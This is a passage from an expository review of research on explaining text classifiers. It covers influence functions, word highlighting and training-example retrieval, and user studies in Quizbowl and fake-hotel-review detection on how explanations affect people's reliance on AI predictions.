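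Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, as the two-word classifier shows. For "great but dull", "dull" counts for the negative prediction and "great" counts against it. Of the two negative training reviews that contain "dull", C supports the prediction by 0.24 and B opposes it by 0.16, so the average support is 0.04. C is the only negative training review that contains "great", so the average for "great" is 0.24. By the standard of the first experiment, the explanations conflict, yet both are correct. Leave-one-out retraining gives the same order, with 0.10 for "dull" and 0.60 for "great".

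Testing whether either explanation is faithful requires deleting the highlighted words, or retraining the model without the retrieved training examples, and checking how the prediction changes. Han and colleagues retrained the model to test influence functions, but they didn't report how the prediction itself changed when they deleted highlighted words.

### The manager and the secretary

BERT correctly labelled the manager pair "entailed". These are some of the training pairs with the most extreme influence scores:

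| Effect | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | "Because you're having fun." | "Because you're having fun." | Entailed |
| Supporting | "Inverse price caps." | "Inward caps on price." | Entailed |
| Supporting | "Do it now, think 'bout it later." | "Don't think about it now, just do it." | Entailed |
| Opposing | "H'm, yes, that might be, said John." | "Yes, that might be the case, said John." | Not entailed |

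In all of these examples, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, sometimes in a different order. None of them is about managers or turns a passive sentence into an active one. Han and colleagues suspect that the model reached the right answer by counting shared words, without having learned how the passive works. Highlighting couldn't easily have raised this suspicion, because every word of the test hypothesis also appears in its premise.

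Some of the labels look doubtful. Many readers would say that John's first remark does entail the second, and "inward caps" is an odd paraphrase of "inverse caps". Since influence rankings favour examples that are hard for the model to fit, these pairs may have been retrieved partly because they are outliers.

To go beyond one example, Han and colleagues compared the influence of every training pair with its lexical overlap, the rate at which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. If the model relies on overlap, both strongly supporting and strongly opposing pairs should have a lot of it, and pairs with little influence should have less. They therefore fitted a curve of the form

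overlap = a + b × influence + c × influence²

A positive c means the curve is U-shaped, with high overlap at both ends. Influence is measured in standard deviations, so a c of 0.0033 adds 0.33 to the overlap of a pair ten standard deviations from the mean. They repeated the analysis for negation, because words like "not" may be an artifact that favours the label "not entailed". The coefficients below are averages, multiplied by 1,000.

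| Inputs explained | c for overlap | c for negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted "entailed" | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, predicted "not entailed" | 3.30 | – |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS, truly entailed | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the measure responds to the input. When "the lawyers saw the professor" became "the lawyers did not see the professor", negation became more prominent among the influential training pairs and overlap much less prominent. Overlap also seems to matter less for ordinary sentences than for HANS, which suggests that a test designed around an artifact can exaggerate how much the model relies on that artifact elsewhere.

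But the coefficient for HANS is almost the same whichever label the model chose, so knowing that the influential examples share many words would not help anyone guess the prediction. Han and colleagues also warn that an artifact may appear in the influential examples even if the model did not use it.

The pattern may also depend on how one calculates influence, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used last-layer scores, found barely more overlap than random choice gives. Han and colleagues measured the word overlap between the two halves of each training pair, and they describe those pairs as apparently far from the test input. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites them as finding that influential examples share many words with the test input.

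### After BERT

These results are dated because they describe two small classifiers, each trained on 10,000 examples, and developers today often adapt language models with billions of parameters instead. Researchers have compared ways of ranking training examples on such models, but those comparisons did not include word highlights.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, adapted two 7-billion-parameter models to several tasks, including labelling sentences with one of five emotions. For each test sentence, they checked whether the training example ranked as most influential expressed the same emotion. The emotions matched 27% to 44% of the time when they ranked examples by influence functions or gradient products, and 88% to 92% of the time when they ranked them by similarity between internal representations. They attribute the low rates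 to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the possibility that changing the parameters may not change the model's behaviour.

The gap is large, but the test assumes the most influential example must have the same label, which favours similarity. An example with a different label can have a large influence by opposing the prediction. The result shows that influence functions on these models are bad at finding examples of the same class, but not what would have happened after retraining.

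Agreement between methods has also weakened. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters. Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with those based on text similarity, and correlations overall were considerably lower than Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reported for BERT. The models generated text, so classifiers may behave differently.

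Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training examples another method would rank higher. Between methods of the same kind, they often could, even when the full rankings correlated weakly. However, the test fits a separate weight for each input, and that weight can be negative, so a method that ranked everything in reverse would also count as a good predictor. A developer could use such a method to reconstruct the other ranking, but a reader shown the top five from each might see very different texts.

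*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested data attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler baselines were competitive.

### Tracing a highlight back to the training data

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, join the two calculations to find out why a highlighted word matters and which words in the training examples are responsible:

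1. Use gradients to find the word in the input that the prediction depends on most.
2. Treat that word's score as the output to explain, and calculate each training example's influence on it.
3. In the most influential training examples, replace one word at a time with an "unknown word" marker and see how much the influence changes.

Step 2 uses the same influence formula as before, with the word's score in place of the model's output.

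In the two-word classifier, the score of "dull" is its weight, −1.4. A second copy of C would lower that weight by 0.16, while a second copy of B would raise it by 0.24. C is therefore the main reason "dull" counts for so much more than "great". Training had to make "great but dull" negative despite the word "great", and it did so partly by pushing the weight of "dull" below −1. Without C, the two weights would be equal in size, as the earlier retraining showed. This explanation requires both the weights and the list of influential reviews.

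Meng and colleagues used the method on a reviewer's remark that the "best way" to enjoy a film was to lower one's expectations. A classifier misclassified the remark because it relied on "best". The training sentences that contributed to that score included "another best of the year selection", so the model had apparently learned to treat "best" as praise and did not distinguish the different sense here.

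Meng and colleagues also tested the scores by altering the training data. For each test review, they chose influential training reviews, replaced a word in each with a synonym so that the model would rely less on the right word, and retrained. With one altered review per test review, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.2% to 68.1%, and with 20 it fell to zero. The dataset has as many test reviews as training reviews (25,000 of each), so even one alteration per test review could affect much of the training data. They compared the results with unaltered data, not with random synonyms, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with influence.

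Kowal and colleagues do something similar in large language models, but replace the word's score with a direction in the model's internal representations that stands for a concept, such as "evil". They identify the training data that affects how strongly the model activates that direction. This helps with filtering out data that causes a general kind of behaviour. It explains a single classification less directly, because someone has to choose the concept first.

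### Highlighting words in the training examples

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) start from the retrieved examples instead. Their method, training-feature attribution, finds influential or similar training texts and highlights the words that account for the texts' influence. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each training word. A developer can read the highlighted texts or count which words come up most often in them.

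This can expose artifacts that highlighting the input can't. In a HANS pair, every word of the hypothesis is a shared word, so highlighting one reveals nothing about overlap. An ordinary training pair also contains words that aren't shared, so highlighting only the shared ones is informative. When the researchers combined Euclidean similarity with gradients, the top highlighted word was a shared one in 72% of cases, compared with 38% for relative influence with gradients and 17% for random choice.

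They also used film reviews in which the writer gives a score, such as "6/10". Reversing the score flipped the model's prediction for 34% of the test reviews, so the model was using the score. Highlighting the input with integrated gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for 78% of the reviews. For the combined methods, the figure ranged from 48% to 99%, depending on the combination.

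On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the retrieved examples led the researchers to an artifact nobody had reported. The most influential examples usually had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but the model changed its answer only 23% of the time. As with Han and colleagues' overlap measure, the researchers got only a hypothesis from the examples and had to alter the inputs to get evidence for it. A developer also needs test inputs that contain the artifact, which is a serious limitation if nobody suspects it yet.

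A user study tested whether nine graduate students who had experience with similar models could find artifacts this way. The researchers planted patterns in a set of film reviews, for example by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews. In the test reviews, these patterns no longer predicted the label. Each student did three tasks, each with a different explanation method and a different kind of planted pattern, and saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified. They could also type in their own text and see the model's prediction.

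| What participants saw | Planted artifacts found | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples chosen by relative influence | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Input words highlighted by integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training examples with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most people gave up early when they had only training examples. They had to compare whole reviews and guess what they had in common, and a single adjective is easy to miss. The planted artifacts were all single words, which favours highlighting, so the result might have differed for a pattern like lexical overlap.

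With nine people, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance or to which artifact was paired with which method. Nobody worked without an explanation, so the study can't show how much people would have found just by trying texts on the model. The students also knew there was an artifact to find, and the model had misclassified every review they saw. They never had to predict the model's output or decide whether to believe it.

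## Quizbowl: highlights and retrieved evidence during play

Unlike those students, someone who uses a classifier for advice doesn't know when it is wrong, and may have only seconds to decide whether to accept its answer. In 2019, Feng and Boyd-Graber put people in this position by giving them a computer teammate in the trivia game Quizbowl.

### A trivia game as text classification

A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer. The words appear one at a time, with the obscure clues first and the easy ones last. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, give the example of a question that opens with the role the librettist played at an opera's premiere and ends by asking for the Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". A player who thinks they know the answer presses a buzzer, which stops the question. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong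 one loses five, so guessing gains points on average if the chance of being right is above one in three. Waiting for more clues improves that chance but gives an opponent time to buzz first.

Naming *The Magic Flute* doesn't look much like sorting reviews into positive and negative. But the same answers come up again and again, and most have a Wikipedia page. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat the task as classification. The input is the part of the question that has appeared so far and the categories are Wikipedia pages, about 25,000 of which occur as answers in their training questions. (A few answers have no page, such as "ways Sean Bean has died in films".)

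Having so many categories changes the person's job, because a player who rejects "Copernicus" still has to think of someone else.

### A teammate that answers by searching

The computer teammate worked like a search engine. Its collection contained Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, each labelled with its answer. It looked for the document that best matched the question so far and gave that document's label as its guess. The matching relied mainly on tf-idf, a standard way of weighting words:

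weight = count in the document × log(number of documents / number of documents that contain the word)

In a collection of 100,000 documents, a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7 per appearance, while a word that occurs in ten has a weight of 9.2. A rare name like "Kisangani" can therefore determine the answer to a question about the Congo River almost by itself.

Players could get three kinds of help. "Guesses" listed the computer's top ten answers with their scores. "Evidence" showed snippets for the top guess, taken from the documents that best matched the question. "Highlights" marked words in the question that the search engine had also picked out in those documents. When evidence was also on, highlights marked words in the snippets too.

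The evidence is retrieved by similarity, and it is unusually faithful because the best-matching document supplies the answer. Leave-one-out testing requires no retraining, because if that document is deleted from the collection, the computer takes its answer from the next one. The highlights depend on the same match, since they are the words that the question shares with the evidence. The experiment didn't use LIME for the highlights or influence functions for the evidence. It compared two ways of showing one match, which is a narrower comparison than one between independent explanation methods.

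Feng and Boyd-Graber chose this system because explanations of a neural network are only approximate, and they wanted to study how well each form of explanation communicates, leaving faithfulness for later. Although the system was simple, others like it had already beaten top trivia players.

### What the players did

The researchers collected 160 new questions, so that nobody could have seen them before. They recruited 40 experts from an online forum for Quizbowl enthusiasts and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each kind of help could be on or off, which makes eight combinations, including no help. For every question, a random draw picked the combination, favouring those the player had seen least. This let the researchers compare each player's performance across combinations, which matters because players' skill varies so much.

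Experts competed against each other in real time and could stop whenever they liked. Novices played without opponents and had to answer at least 20 questions and finish with a positive score. After dropping people who answered very few questions, Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

A simple average for each combination could mislead, because one combination might have come up more often with easy questions or strong players. They therefore fitted a linear regression separately for each group:

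chance of a right answer = baseline + effect of the combination + effect of the player + effect of the question + effect of the buzzing position

For experts, the regression also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one. Each of the eight combinations had its own coefficient, so the regression could detect whether two kinds of help together did more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, for example, that highlights alone add 10 percentage points and evidence alone adds 8. A combined gain of 23 points would be 5 more than the sum, and a combined gain of 12 would be 6 less.

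### Experts and novices

Experts benefited most from highlights, and novices from evidence. Showing both gave experts a gain beyond the two separate effects but gave novices none. Novices did worse with guesses and evidence together than expected from the separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that novices were overloaded with information, and think that experts know when they can safely look away from the question.

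The computer's help also changed when people buzzed. Novices waited much longer than experts without it, but buzzed at about the same point with it, although they were less accurate. Highlights sped up both groups more than any other kind of help. Novices got more questions right early on, but they also buzzed too eagerly near the start of questions, when the computer had little text to work from. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts ignored its bad suggestions.

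That conclusion is plausible, but most of the support for it is indirect. The paper doesn't report how often novices gave the computer's wrong guess as their own answer, which would measure overreliance directly. The novices also had no opponent to beat and earned no extra points for speed. Some may have buzzed early just to get through their 20 questions.

### Two questions about famous writers

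One question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax to support the Mexican-American War. The answer was *Civil Disobedience*. The retrieved evidence was a snippet about Thoreau that mentioned the unpaid tax, his opposition to the war and his night in jail. Eight of the twelve experts who answered this question were right. The three who had the evidence all answered correctly before the halfway point, while nobody without it was right until 72% of the question had appeared.

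The snippet explained the computer's guess, but it also gave players facts that would have helped them even without the guess. Chen and colleagues' proof covers explanations drawn from the model alone, so it doesn't apply to the snippet, which adds outside knowledge. The three experts may have learned a lot about Thoreau without learning much about how the computer chooses its answers.

Another question was about a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander called "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence included the remark that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", which fits the question because Osiander wrote the preface. But three experts who saw the evidence rejected the guess and gave other answers, all before the halfway point. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the word "not", which doesn't affect the match but looks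 like a denial to someone reading quickly.

The highlights couldn't have prevented this, because they didn't show how the words were related. They marked "book", "preface" and "Ad Lectorem" because both texts contained them. The researchers picked both cases as illustrations, and each is an anecdote about three players.

### How much the comparison can bear

Highlights appeared inside the question, where players were already looking. Evidence appeared in a separate panel below the question, so players had to look away to read it while more words arrived. The advantage of highlights for experts, who were racing one another, may therefore come from where the highlights appeared. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge this problem and suggest showing every kind of help in the same place. They didn't track players' eye movements, so they can't tell whether a player who saw an explanation used it.

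The conditions also seem to have differed in whether they showed the computer's guess, which matters more for the question of trust. In the published example, the evidence panel has the heading "for Congo River", which reveals the top guess. Highlights alone apparently came without any guess. If so, they can't have helped experts by letting them check the computer's answer, but they may have helped by drawing attention to the rarest and most informative clues.

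The difference between experts and novices is also hard to interpret, because the groups differed in more than knowledge. Experts played against opponents for fun and prizes, while novices played alone for pay. Seven experts answered all 160 questions, supplying 1,120 of the 1,983 expert answers (56%). The novice regression had up to 199 coefficients but only 600 answers, or about three per coefficient and about 75 for each combination of help. Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests for the coefficients, and with so little data, the finding that evidence was best for novices could easily be due to chance.

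The regression also controls for buzzing position, even though the help itself changed that position. Suppose highlights make a novice buzz after 40% of a question instead of 70%, and the novice gets it wrong for lack of clues. The regression can count the mistake as an effect of the early buzz and still give highlights a positive coefficient. The coefficients are therefore closer to measuring how much the help improved accuracy at a given point in the question than to measuring its whole effect on play.

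### Letting a program choose the explanation

If experts and novices need different help, a program might learn what to show each player. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tested this with the same game but used a BERT classifier to make the guesses. Players always saw its top guess, so that any benefit would come from the explanation rather than from seeing the guess.

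The explanation methods also changed. The evidence was the four training questions whose internal representations were closest to the current question's by cosine similarity. HotFlip, a gradient-based method, scored the words in the question to produce the highlights, and the interface then marked the same words in the evidence. Players could also see the top five guesses with confidence scores, or an "Autopilot" that coloured the guess red to recommend buzzing. The explanations again used neither LIME nor influence functions, but the highlights no longer depended on the evidence.

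The selector, a program that chose among 20 combinations of these aids, worked like this:

1. Before each question, it predicted how well the player would do with each combination, using the question's text, the player's record, the computer's confidence and the amount of highlighting.
2. It usually picked a promising combination but sometimes tried one it knew less about.
3. It updated its predictions after seeing the result.

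The score rewarded early answers. A right answer halfway through a question counted for 0.3, and one at the end for only 0.05.

Twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each on their own, and 20 experts played a tournament of 144 questions. In both groups, the people who saw selected explanations scored highest. Experts with selected explanations beat both the experts who saw every explanation and the computer playing alone. Crowdworkers with selected explanations only matched the computer. Crowdworkers without explanations did much worse than the computer, even though they could see its guess.

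The selector's choices for experts eventually matched the order found in the 2019 experiment: question highlights first, then evidence, then the list of guesses. This gives some support to the idea that highlights help experts even when they come from a different model and method. But the order emerged only after about 60 questions, and until then the selector favoured the list of guesses. Each crowdworker played only 60 questions, and the published rankings cover only experts, so the finding that novices prefer evidence remains untested. The samples were also very small, since each player had one condition throughout and an even split would put four or five people in each.

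### When experts hand over the decision

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied reliance more directly in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In 24 matches, 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents explained their answers in writing and gave a confidence score, but didn't use highlights or training examples.

One of the two decisions tested in the matches was whether to mute an AI teammate. During the buzzer questions, the AI could answer without asking anyone, and the human players could mute it for the rest of the game. They had to predict whether its later answers would do more harm than good. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and these teams got 79% of the benefit that perfect foresight would have given them. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it, so players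 learned to anticipate its errors largely by watching it play. Any test of explanations needs to take this into account.

In the bonus rounds, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI suggestions and made a final choice. The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better AI suggestion would have been right 77.6% of the time. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time. But when one AI suggested the same wrong answer as the team, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

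These results fit the earlier description of experts as resistant to bad advice, but committing to an answer first probably made these experts harder to mislead. The study had no novices for comparison.

Gor and colleagues also found that players tended to believe written explanations that quoted the question or closely resembled it, although signs of sound reasoning and of understanding the question better predicted whether the AI was right. This preference for repeated words raises a concern about the kind of highlighting used in 2019, which marks exactly the words that two texts share. Explanations that cited specific clues were associated with a 12% increase in teams abandoning wrong answers, but the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the clues may not be the reason. In the recordings, teams that changed their answers mostly cited agreement between the AIs (54.8%) or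 their own knowledge (35.0%), and rarely the explanations (4.4%).

### Reading the sources instead

People may prefer to check the facts themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims to assess, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false from two documents, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open both documents on the same screen, and then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

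One group saw written reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw a written account of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty score. After each decision, participants ticked what they had based it on.

| | Reasons for verdict | Account of uncertainty | Verdict and score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based the decision on source documents | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
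| Based it on the AI's explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

Across all groups, people relied on the documents in 67.8% of decisions and on explanations in 51.8%. That gap overstates how much people preferred the documents, because the "explanation" in the third group only repeated the verdict and the score. Among people who saw an account of the AI's uncertainty, the difference between documents and explanations wasn't statistically significant. The type of explanation also made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts.

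Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they improved decisions. But a pilot by Warren and colleagues suggested that people were drawn to them. When asked whether each claim was true, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to get people to consider the AI's output.

These documents were part of the model's input when it classified the claim, and they concern that claim, so a reader can use them to check the verdict. A training example, by contrast, influenced the model earlier, through its parameters, and is usually about something else. The Quizbowl evidence had features of both, because it came from the system's labelled collection and also contained facts about the answer. A snippet about Thoreau's poll tax, for example, can confirm who wrote an essay. Most text classifiers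 have no such facts to retrieve. In fake-review detection, a review labelled as fake can't confirm that a different review is fake.

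## Hotel reviews: both kinds of help in spotting fakes

Labelled training reviews could still help people spot fakes if fakes tend to resemble one another. Lai and Tan (2019) tested this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and showed some of them similar training reviews and others highlighted words. Participants didn't have to predict the classifier's output, though in a later experiment, people edited hotel reviews to fool a model.

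### A task that people can't do

The 1,600 reviews cover 20 hotels in Chicago. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and the other 800 were written by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about stays they had only imagined. The label therefore records how each review was produced. Human readers set the standard that a sentiment classifier for film reviews imitates, but a classifier for fake reviews can pick up patterns that people don't notice.

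Lai and Tan used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, much like the two-word classifier. They trained it on 80% of the reviews, and it correctly classified 87% of the remaining 320.

A linear model's weights can be read directly, so it doesn't need LIME. The highlights marked the ten words in each review with the largest weights. One version used the same colour for all ten, and the other, a heatmap, used darker shades of blue for words with larger weights. Neither showed the sign of the weight, so a reader could see that "my" mattered but not whether it counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Lai and Tan left out the sign because they didn't want the colours to reveal the prediction.

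The examples were retrieved by similarity, not with influence functions. Each participant saw both the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the training data, so the pair didn't reveal the prediction either. The SVM doesn't compare reviews with one another to make a prediction, so these examples provide less information about the classifier than the highlights do.

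Each condition had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 20 reviews after practising on three with the answers revealed. Every test review got five judgements per condition. Workers earned five cents per review, plus two cents for each correct answer.

### Explanations without the prediction

People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 54.4% with examples, 55.9% with plain highlights and 57.6% with the heatmap. Both kinds of highlighting improved accuracy significantly compared with no help, but the improvement from examples was not quite significant (p = 0.056). The difference between the heatmap and the examples wasn't significant either (p = 0.069), so these results don't establish that highlights work better than examples.

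Participants who had examples also took longer, spending 14.4 minutes on the whole study compared with an average of about 11 across all conditions. Lai and Tan suggest that reading two extra reviews is tiring and that people find it hard to judge how similar two texts are.

The highlights may have worked mainly because of the three practice reviews. One of them was deceptive and had "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in the test reviews. A highlighted "my" only helps someone who has a reason to connect it with one of the two labels. Lai and Tan say the improvement might not have happened without practice.

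### How much of the gain is compliance?

Showing the prediction helped far more. People who saw only the prediction got 61.9% of the reviews right, and those who also saw an explanation did better. The table includes a group that saw the prediction with randomly highlighted words, and a group that learned that the model was about 87% accurate. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) gives the rates at which people followed right and wrong predictions.

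| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Followed the model | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Accuracy at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| Random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% | 67.3% |
| Similar reviews | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| Real heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% | 71.2% |
| Stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% | 71.9% |

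The last column comes from a simple calculation. Imagine someone who follows the model at a fixed rate t, regardless of whether it is right. When the model is right, which is 87% of the time, this person is right whenever they follow it. In the other 13% of cases, they are right whenever they don't. So

accuracy = 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) = 0.13 + 0.74t

At t = 0.787, the rate for the real heatmap, this gives 71.2%. The participants scored 72.5%, only 1.3 percentage points more than people would score by following the model just as often but at random.

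The small remainder equals the gap between the rates of following right and wrong predictions, multiplied by 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.23. Someone who could perfectly tell right predictions from wrong ones would have a gap of 100 points and so gain about 23 points of accuracy. With the real heatmap, the gap was 5.3 points, which added 1.2 points of accuracy.

The heatmap hardly changed the gap, which was already 5.1 points when people saw only the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised accuracy by 10.6 points, all of which is explained by people following the classifier more often (0.74 × 14.3 = 10.6). The retrieved reviews raised accuracy by 7.8 points, of which 7.7 are explained the same way. These results suggest that both kinds of explanation helped by getting people to do what the classifier suggested.

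But when the classifier was wrong, people were less accurate with explanations than without them. Those who saw only the prediction answered correctly in 40.0% of these cases, compared with 30.2% for those shown similar reviews and 25.9% for those shown the heatmap. Both explanations seem to have increased overreliance on the classifier.

Lai and Tan read the same figures more favourably. They conclude that people can "somewhat" tell right predictions from wrong ones, because all five groups followed right predictions more often. But the difference was significant only in the random-heatmap and stated-accuracy groups, neither of which saw a real explanation. The classifier also got only about 42 of the 320 test reviews wrong, so each group made roughly 210 judgements on wrong predictions, and each rate for those predictions could easily be off by several points. The study could therefore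 have missed a modest benefit from either explanation.

Following the model more was still sensible. A participant who always agreed with it would have scored 87%, well above every group in the table. Even the people who knew its accuracy overruled it in a fifth of cases, usually wrongly. However, the task gives explanations little chance to help anyone find errors. Chen and colleagues argue that highlights can do that only by prompting people to use what they already know, and people who score 51.1% unaided know almost nothing useful about fake hotel reviews.

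The exit survey, which asked participants whether the hints had influenced their decisions, also fits this account. In the heatmap group, those who said yes were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for those who said no. Lai and Tan describe those who said yes as people who found the hints useful, but being influenced by a good classifier would be enough to produce that difference.

### Random words and a claimed coin flip

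If explanations work by making people more compliant, their content may not matter much. Lai and Tan tested this by highlighting the same number of words at random. People followed the prediction 73.4% of the time with the random heatmap and 64.4% of the time without highlights. Random highlighting therefore produced 9.0 of the 14.3 percentage points that the real heatmap added.

People followed the model significantly more often with the real heatmap than with the random one. Lai and Tan take this as a sign that people can get valuable information from the weights. People may have learned something from the highlighted words, but it doesn't seem to have helped them find errors. Accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the real heatmap, slightly less than the 3.9 points that following the model more often would be expected to add. People also followed wrong predictions more often with the real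 heatmap (74.1%) than with the random one (65.9%), although that difference could be due to chance. The real highlights were apparently more plausible, meaning that people found them more convincing.

Stated accuracy figures had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told other groups that the model was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, but its predictions stayed the same.

| Claimed accuracy | Followed the model | People's accuracy |
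|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 50%, "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |

Claiming that the model was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice, made people follow its predictions about as often as showing them similar reviews did (74.5% and 74.8%). Writing the figure as "5 out of 10" removed most of the effect. It seems that many participants didn't work out what the percentage meant and took any extra detail as a reason to follow the prediction.

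This is why a rise in accuracy isn't enough to show that an explanation works. If the model had been wrong more often than right, the same increase in how often people followed its predictions would have lowered their scores.

### Why "Chicago" is deceptive

The participant who looked for "my" had learned a rule from a single practice review. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* whether proper training would let people use the classifier's patterns themselves. The classifier treats "Chicago" as a sign of deception because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it. Few readers would guess this reason from seeing the word highlighted. The pattern may not hold for hotels in other cities, since a writer who mentions Chicago in a review of a New York hotel may be making a specific comparison.

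They used the same reviews and a similar SVM that was 86.3% accurate, and wrote two kinds of tutorial. One was a list of guidelines from earlier research on these reviews. For example, deceptive reviews mention more things outside the hotel, such as husbands and vacations, while genuine ones use more concrete words about space, such as "small" or "bathroom".

The other tutorial used ten training reviews. For each one, a participant guessed the label, then saw the true label, the model's prediction and the ten heaviest words, in green if they counted towards "genuine" and red if they counted towards "deceptive". These reviews served to teach the model's general patterns, so they weren't example retrieval in the usual sense of explaining one prediction. The researchers chose them in three ways:

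- **Random:** any ten training reviews.
- **Coverage:** the procedure from the LIME paper for covering many important words.
- **Spaced repetition:** a new procedure that favours important words that come up again at least three reviews later, since people remember things better when they meet them repeatedly.

Afterwards, each group of 80 people judged 20 new reviews without any help.

| Tutorial | Accuracy afterwards | Said it was useful |
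|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random reviews | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Reviews chosen for coverage | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Reviews chosen for spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the guidelines and the random reviews did significantly better than having no tutorial, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Choosing the examples carefully had no visible benefit. Random reviews had the highest score but the lowest approval, so people's opinions of a tutorial were again a poor guide to how much it helped them.

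Lai and colleagues also had 16 engineering students think aloud while they worked. Of the 12 who saw selected reviews, 7 memorised words or matched patterns, and one recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words suggested a review was genuine or deceptive, and made up their own reasons. Han and colleagues had raised the same problem with highlights in general.

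Another weakness of the tutorials was that the model happened to classify all ten chosen reviews correctly, so participants couldn't have learned from them when to doubt it. Lai and colleagues agree that the tutorials failed to establish the right level of trust.

### Colours that give the answer away

In a second experiment, all participants took the tutorial that combined guidelines with spaced repetition, then judged the test reviews with different kinds of help. The rates of following come from Lai.

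| Help during the test | Accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | – | – |
| Highlights without sign | 57.8% | – | – |
| Red and green highlights | 70.7% | – | – |
| Red and green highlights, prediction | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and stated accuracy | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

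Without the prediction, highlights without a sign no longer helped, but red and green highlights worked almost as well as they did with it. Lai and colleagues welcome this result because people can reach a similar accuracy without the stronger influence of a stated prediction.

But readers can probably infer the prediction from the colours. The SVM's prediction depends on the sum of its weights, so if most of the heaviest words are red, a reader can guess that the model classified the review as deceptive. In the researchers' example, seven of the ten highlighted words are red, including "chicago" and "my", and the model did classify the review as deceptive. Participants could have gained ten points by counting colours, which would be a success for simulatability but wouldn't show that they understood what makes a review look fake.

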